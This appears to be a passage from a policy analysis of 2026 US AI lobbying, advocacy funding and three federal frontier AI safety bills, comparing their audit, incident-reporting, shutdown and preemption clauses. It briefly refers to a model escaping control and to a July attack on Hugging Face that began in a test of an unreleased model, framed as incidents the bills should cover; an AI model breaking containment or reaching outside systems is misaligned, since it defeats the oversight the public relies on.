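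Both networks avoided most close contests in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, relays his figures: the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports a late exception, in which Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group supported an unsuccessful Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

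Winning candidates don't always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. The group may still get what it wants if it can stop bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate, and most bills need 60 votes. Four Republicans would have to support a bill that every Democrat wanted, so a well-funded opponent could concentrate on the few who might.

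In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Legislators may take that as a reason to act, but it isn't evidence of which audit clause works.

### The charge of capture as a lobbying tool

A company or investor that wants to defeat a rule has a good reason to call it regulatory capture. The charge appeals to people who distrust big companies, including many who would normally favour regulation, and turns their distrust against a rule that would restrain those companies. Some who accuse Anthropic of capture invest in its competitors or in start-ups that expect to face the rules.

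An allegation of capture should be weighed as evidence in the same way as a company's support. An investor who would lose money from a rule might be 90 per cent likely to allege capture if the allegation were true and 70 per cent likely if it were false. An assessor who began at even odds would then raise the probability of capture only to 56 per cent on hearing the allegation. Evidence that a particular clause shuts out a specific rival would raise that probability much more, and the assessor can look for it in the rule's text.

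It also helps to ask what change would satisfy someone who alleges capture. An investor who says a rule crushes start-ups should stop opposing it, or at least change the argument, once legislators exempt start-ups. If the investor then objects that the rule will help China, the new objection may be sound, but capture was not the investor's main objection.

People on the same side can also disagree about industry influence in ways that suit their side. Andreessen, who has warned of a government-protected AI cartel, is a major funder of Leading the Future. In Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer, who heads an affiliated group, calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at arm's length. Both positions are reasonable if the aim is to hear from many companies so that one or two don't dominate. They are harder to reconcile if industry advice counts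 as expertise when it opposes a rule and as capture when it supports one. In the same article, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, treats companies more evenly and would let no AI company write the rules.

### Advocacy groups and their donors

Groups that campaign for the public interest have interests of their own. A group that warns of disaster may raise more money when people are frightened, and its staff may hope for jobs in the agency they want Congress to create. The group may also depend on a company that would gain from its proposals.

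Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, the non-profit at the head of the Public First network, show how hard it can be to trace such dependence. In February 2026 newspapers widely reported the first $20 million as money for candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor the group had said so publicly until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the silence had probably helped the group, because politicians believed a rich company was funding its election campaigns. Anthropic (2026) stated, when it gave another $20 million in July, that neither gift could be used in federal, state or local elections.

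The restriction only partly separates Anthropic from election spending. American tax rules prevent such a non-profit from making election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean half its spending or more. Each dollar that Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the group spend nearly another dollar of someone else's money on elections. Anthropic's staff can also give directly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports Amodei's own gift, which the super PAC can spend on campaigns, and Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports another $2.15 million from other employees in one quarter. In April the company also set up a committee, funded by employees' contributions of up to $5,000 a year, that gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's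 *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Critics can also overstate Anthropic's share of the funding. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. But the group had already raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Adding Anthropic's July gift to both totals makes its share about 40 per cent. The group doesn't disclose its other donors, though its leader told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. Leading the Future's non-profit arm can likewise pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

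An assessor can put four questions to any advocacy group, whichever side it is on:

- Who pays for it, and would they profit from the rule?
- Has it ever opposed a rule that its main donors wanted?
- Does it ever reject a bill of the kind it usually supports?
- Do its allies have different donors?

The third question matters because support from a group that backs nearly everything provides little evidence. Suppose a safety bill is equally likely to be good or bad. If a group backs 95 per cent of good bills and 90 per cent of bad ones, its support raises the probability that the bill is good only to 51 per cent. Its refusal is more informative, lowering the probability to 33 per cent. Support from a group that backed 70 per cent of good bills and 20 per cent of bad ones would raise the probability from 50 to 78 per cent. The same reasoning applies to opposition from think tanks that oppose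 nearly every regulation.

The fourth question prevents double counting. If endorsements from two independent groups each double the odds that a bill is good, together they raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. If one donor funds both groups and decides what they say, the second endorsement adds nothing, and the probability should rise only to 67 per cent. Anthropic and Public First Action fall somewhere between these cases, because Public First Action has donors besides Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much those donors influence its positions until it names them.

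## A worked assessment of the federal AI safety bills of 2026

Three federal proposals from 2026 all address safety reports, outside evaluators, a power to stop a dangerous model, and the future of state law. Much of the argument about them has been about who wrote them, so they are a good test of the procedure. An editor would give them to the assessors labelled Texts A, B and C. Anyone who followed the news in October will recognise at least one, so the assessors would have to rely mainly on the sponsor swap.

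### What the three texts require

Text A is a complete bill. Text B is a draft that the law firm Baker Botts (2026) and the journalists Stanciuc and Hashim (2026) have described. Text C is a revision of Text A. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the sponsor of Text C had released a summary but no bill text, so "as A" in the table means only that no change from Text A has been announced.

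| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Anyone training a model with over 10²⁶ operations. "Large": also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The largest developers. The sponsor's June plan covered those with very large models and either over $500 million a year from AI or over $1 billion a year in AI research | As A |
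| Duties | All: report on each new model and on serious incidents. Large: publish a safety framework and commission a yearly audit. Very large: outside evaluation at least every six months | Test models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, report incidents, undergo regular outside evaluation | A's duties, wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new AI |
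| Evaluators' licensing and pay | The Department of Commerce licenses those who evaluate very large developers. Yearly auditors need no licence, and their fees can't depend on results | They register with Commerce and certify themselves. The developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | As A |
| Rule-making power | Broad | Almost none | As A |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | As A |
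| Risk required | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | As A |
| State law | Bars state duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no expiry date | Bars the same, and also state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides only weaker state laws |

Texts A and B set the same threshold for the size of a risk, but they cover different causes. Text A covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, a model escaping control, and cyberattacks or crimes such as theft and murder that a model commits without human oversight. According to Baker Botts, Text B covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make nerve gas.

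### Whether they improve on state law

The baseline is SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under these laws, a developer can still drop a costly promise from its own safety framework. Text A would make that harder. Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

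Text A defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass this test even with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. Some reasonable assessors might accept this as ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, while others might want a fixed limit on the risk because the people who would suffer the damage may get few of the benefits.

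Failing the evaluation carries no penalty of its own either. Under Text A, a very large developer faces fines if it doesn't hire an evaluator, withholds access or misses a report. A developer that rejects the evaluator's advice has to tell Commerce, but can still release the model unless Commerce's regulations require the recommended correction or the Secretary issues an emergency order. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that this lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model.

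ARI also points out that Text A would override state laws immediately, while its system of evaluators would take years to set up. Suppose it became law on 1 July 2027:

- On that day, states would lose the power to impose the affected duties.
- By 28 December 2027, Commerce would have to open a channel for incident reports and issue its rules for evaluators.
- By 1 July 2028, large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors.
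- If Commerce licensed the first evaluator that same day, very large developers would have until July 2029 to hire one, and the first evaluation might not arrive until January 2030.

Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins. It should also clarify which state laws the bill overrides. Text A bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but doesn't define "new". If "new" means created after the bill passes, SB 53 would survive. Hashim reads the clause as overriding SB 53, and a court would probably have to decide.

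The preemption clause is also broader than the bill's duties. Text A regulates developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, but it limits what states can ask of anyone who builds or owns an AI model. On incident reporting, the clause covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation", whether or not it could lead to a catastrophe. The clause might therefore preempt a state law that requires the developer of a hospital's diagnostic AI to report dangerous errors. The wording supports ARI's warning about this risk to patients and consumers.

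Text B is better than Text A in some places. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a useful test of their reporting rules. Text A requires developers to report a "loss of control" but doesn't define it, so a developer that could still switch off its agents might argue that it had never lost control. Text B requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, according to its sponsor's account in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Hashim also credits Text B with good provisions on companies' security.

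But Hashim says Text B would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since states couldn't set these standards either, only Congress could tighten the rules as models improved. Text B would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Eight states have sued OpenAI, asking a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Text B might rule out such an order.

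Text C keeps Text A's gains and lets stronger state laws survive. This has mattered more since November, when Democrats won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, and further state AI laws became more likely. But it is hard to decide which laws are stronger, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide. Suppose a state law covers more companies than the federal one but gives them 15 days to report an incident instead of three. A judge could call either law more protective. The bill should therefore require a duty-by-duty comparison and let the state keep its 15-day rule for companies the federal law leaves out.

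### Who gains and who pays

All three proposals exempt companies that only build products on other developers' models. The proposals' effects on start-ups that train their own frontier models are less obvious. Each invented company in this table has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its yearly figures have stayed the same for three years. The last column uses the thresholds from the June plan by Text B's sponsor.

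| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no sales | $0 | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| Start-up with some sales | $40 million | $500 million | Lighter duties | "Large" developer's duties | Exempt |
| Established developer | $3 billion | $5 billion | Heavier duties | "Very large" developer's duties | Full duties |

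Text B is harder on the start-up with no sales, because a company can meet the June thresholds through high spending alone. Text A is harder on the start-up with some sales. A $2 million audit would cost that company 5 per cent of its revenue but only 0.4 per cent of its AI spending. Neither cost is likely to keep a company out of the market.

Commerce could raise Text A's thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper, but the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations unless Congress amended it.

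Most of the saving from overriding state law would again go to the biggest developers. The largest hidden benefit an assessor would look for is a limit on developers' liability. Text A doesn't cap what developers owe to people their models injure, and Text B's sponsor says it preserves states' common law on liability.

An order to stop a model could cost far more than any audit. Under Text A, the Secretary's first order can last up to 45 days, in which time a developer that earns $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.5 billion. If that loss were the only cost, the order would break even if it lowered the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 5 percentage points.

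### Who checks developers and who can stop them

Developers would choose their own evaluators under all three proposals, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Text A has stronger safeguards against lenient evaluators. Commerce must revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer ignored it. Commerce can also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, although Text A doesn't require a random sample.

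Other clauses in Text A weaken those safeguards. Licensed evaluators can't be sued over a catastrophe unless a victim or the victim's representative proves wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", so a careless evaluator has less to lose. The ban on fees that depend on results covers the yearly auditors, but the bill leaves licensed evaluators' pay to later regulations.

Text B bans such fees but lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. He also asks whether a developer that trusts itself to pick a good evaluator would trust its rivals to do the same, which amounts to a sponsor swap.

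The proposals differ most on the power to stop a model. Under Text A, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, and can do so without notice if the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts up to 45 days, and until a final order replaces it, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. The developer can demand a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them after making a new finding. A court can overturn an arbitrary or unlawful final order.

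Under Text B, Commerce has to persuade a federal judge, who decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge must also consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, adds that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster. Mowshowitz notes that Text B allows a temporary order without notice to the developer, so a judge could still act quickly.

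Suppose that, on the evidence, a model has a 20 per cent chance of soon enabling a cyberattack that does $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, and stopping the model would cost its developer $2.5 billion. The Secretary could stop it under Text A, which doesn't require officials to weigh the developer's losses, but a judge applying Text B might refuse to.

Suppose the Secretary wants to punish a developer for criticising the president. Text A would let him issue a provisional order taking the developer's main product off the market for weeks on thin evidence, and no court could review that evidence until he issued a final order. He would have to notify Congress within three days and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but the developer would still lose a lot of money while the first was in force. Text B would require him to convince a judge before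 he could take the product off the market.

As a middle course, Congress could let the Secretary stop a model at once but require a judge's approval within ten days, with the evaluator's evidence counting in Commerce's favour. Mowshowitz also suggests an immediate order that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

### Two reasonable scorecards

Two careful assessors could agree on all these facts and still score the proposals differently. In this illustration, the first worries most about a dangerous release and the second about officials abusing their power. The scores run from 0 to 4, as in the Northgate example, with the first assessor's score first in each pair.

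| Criterion | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm, compared with state law | 3 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Spares companies that pose little risk | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Can be enforced | 3 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Keeps existing protections | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Guards against abuse of power | 2 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 1 |
| Total out of 20 | 13 and 12 | 9 and 12 | 14 and 13 |

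Both assessors prefer Text C to Text A because the main difference between the two texts so far is that C preserves stronger state laws. An assessor who cares a great deal about having one national rule might prefer A. The choice between A and B depends mostly on how much the assessor trusts the executive branch. If the second assessor doubled the weight of the last criterion, Text B would score highest, with 16 points to C's 14 and A's 13.

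Text C's scores are provisional. Its sponsor could still change the emergency power or define "more protective" badly.

### Whose texts they are

Text A is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Text C is the revision that Trahan outlined on 19 November. Text B is the draft that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October. Its main provisions appear in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

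Some features that these and other accounts note in Anthropic's draft are also in the FRONTIER Act. Coverage of the draft often mentions its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold, so if that is too high, it counts against both texts. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's draft for letting a court halt a model's use inside the company, which he says earlier rules did not allow. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary halt internal use too.

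The next step is to trace how each text took shape. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the June draft would have blocked state rules on AI development in general, while the July bill's preemption covers only three functions. Trahan's press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases, credits seven weeks of feedback with narrowing the preemption. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit, which makes the narrower preemption permanent. To find out whether a company asked for this, an assessor would need the comments the sponsors received.

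Trahan's revision moves away from what the industry wanted, since companies have generally asked for a single national rule. Anthropic's draft can't yet be a case of capture, because Congress hasn't adopted any of it. If a later version of the FRONTIER Act drops the licensing of evaluators or replaces emergency orders with court petitions, an assessor should check whether the wording came from Anthropic.

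### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Calvin said passing it would leave Americans less protected against catastrophic risks than they are now. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, called it "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz doubted that it would make people safer than doing nothing, and accused Anthropic of putting its business and political interests ahead of safety. Hashim made a similar accusation and said the draft could prevent stronger laws just as Congress had become willing to pass them.

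Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own standard the draft shouldn't override state law. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that when Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, it said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as that framework. Bores said the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state law.

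Bullock gave Anthropic credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which he said was more than other leading developers had done, but he thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act. He considered Anthropic's draft much weaker than the act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He thought it improved on the act by having evaluators work with a developer continuously and by giving them better access to information, although he thought the access clause had constitutional problems. Continuous evaluation is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the FRONTIER Act already requires "ongoing assessment" of very large developers.

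Sacks has argued since 2025 that rules backed by Anthropic hurt start-ups. If the draft keeps the June thresholds, it would cover a start-up that has no revenue but spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. His complaint is therefore accurate for a few very well-funded start-ups, but most would never spend close to that much. Legislators who want to protect the well-funded ones could add a minimum revenue threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does.

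### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi quotes. He said members of Congress had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He also said the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came from California law and should probably be reconsidered.

Cimino said the power to stop a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that officials never do. Anthropic has reason to fear abuse after its dispute with the Pentagon. In a separate case, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI says the controls in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public and amounted to an improvised licensing system.

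Bullock thinks the argument about abuse is reasonable even for someone who takes safety seriously, because a hostile president could misuse rule-making and shutdown powers more easily than anything else in the FRONTIER Act. The argument explains why Anthropic's draft gives a judge a role. It does less to explain why evaluators certify themselves or why state courts couldn't suspend a model, since neither clause restrains a president.

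The FRONTIER Act also limits the executive by making the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can sue to block any restriction imposed on that ground by other means. An administration could still try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction.

Cimino promised that Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The company is also working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators, ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, and policies that would let the government adjust the pace of AI development. Assessors should score these changes when they appear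 in a draft.

### Separating the text from the author

Some criticisms of the draft would apply whoever wrote it. Others are about Anthropic.

| Criticism | Is it about the text or the author? | What an assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves (Bullock, Hashim) | Text | Lower the enforcement score |
| State courts can't suspend a model (Calvin) | Text | Lower the score for existing protections |
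| Commerce can't update standards (Hashim) | Text | Lower the score for reducing harm |
| It catches start-ups (Sacks's general complaint) | Text | Check the threshold |
| It is weaker than state law in places (Bores) | Text | Compare the clauses |
| It breaks Anthropic's condition for overriding state law (Bores) | Author | Trust the company's future promises less |
| Anthropic put business before safety (Mowshowitz, Hashim) | Author | Look again for clauses that benefit Anthropic |

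An assessor who rereads the draft for clauses that benefit Anthropic would first find the limits on stopping a model, which would help a company already in conflict with the administration. But these limits would protect OpenAI, Google and any future developer in the same way, and both assessors had already considered them. Learning that Anthropic wrote the draft should therefore change none of the scores, and Anthropic's reputation for caution shouldn't raise them. An assessor who would accept self-certified evaluators from Anthropic but not from xAI should reject the clause, because the law would apply to both.

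Knowing who proposed a rule does help legislators negotiate. Anthropic will presumably support at least the duties it proposed itself, so legislators don't need to offer it broad preemption in return for them.

OpenAI's support for a federal law like the FRONTIER Act adds little to the bill's score. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI would save money if one national law replaced several state ones, so it would probably support that part of the bill whether or not the bill was good. Its support for the Secretary's power to stop a model would be stronger evidence, because that power could cost OpenAI billions, but a general request for federal rules isn't support for that clause.

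The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have interests too. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promotes the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators. The thresholds do spare most small companies, but the start-up with $40 million in revenue would have heavier duties under the bill than under SB 53.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

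None of the three is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

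Trahan may go ahead with her revision without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to Lau and colleagues. She will be in the majority from January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Anthropic's draft has no sponsor in Congress, and the company was still revising its proposals when Amodei published his five principles on 30 November.

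Trahan also has competition within her party. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and says he would reject a federal law that stopped states from going further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he also hopes to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

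Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a law that lets states add stricter rules would be hard to reconcile with that request. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Given the November results, that would require every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trahan may need Republican votes even with a Democratic majority, and Republicans may ask for broader preemption in return.
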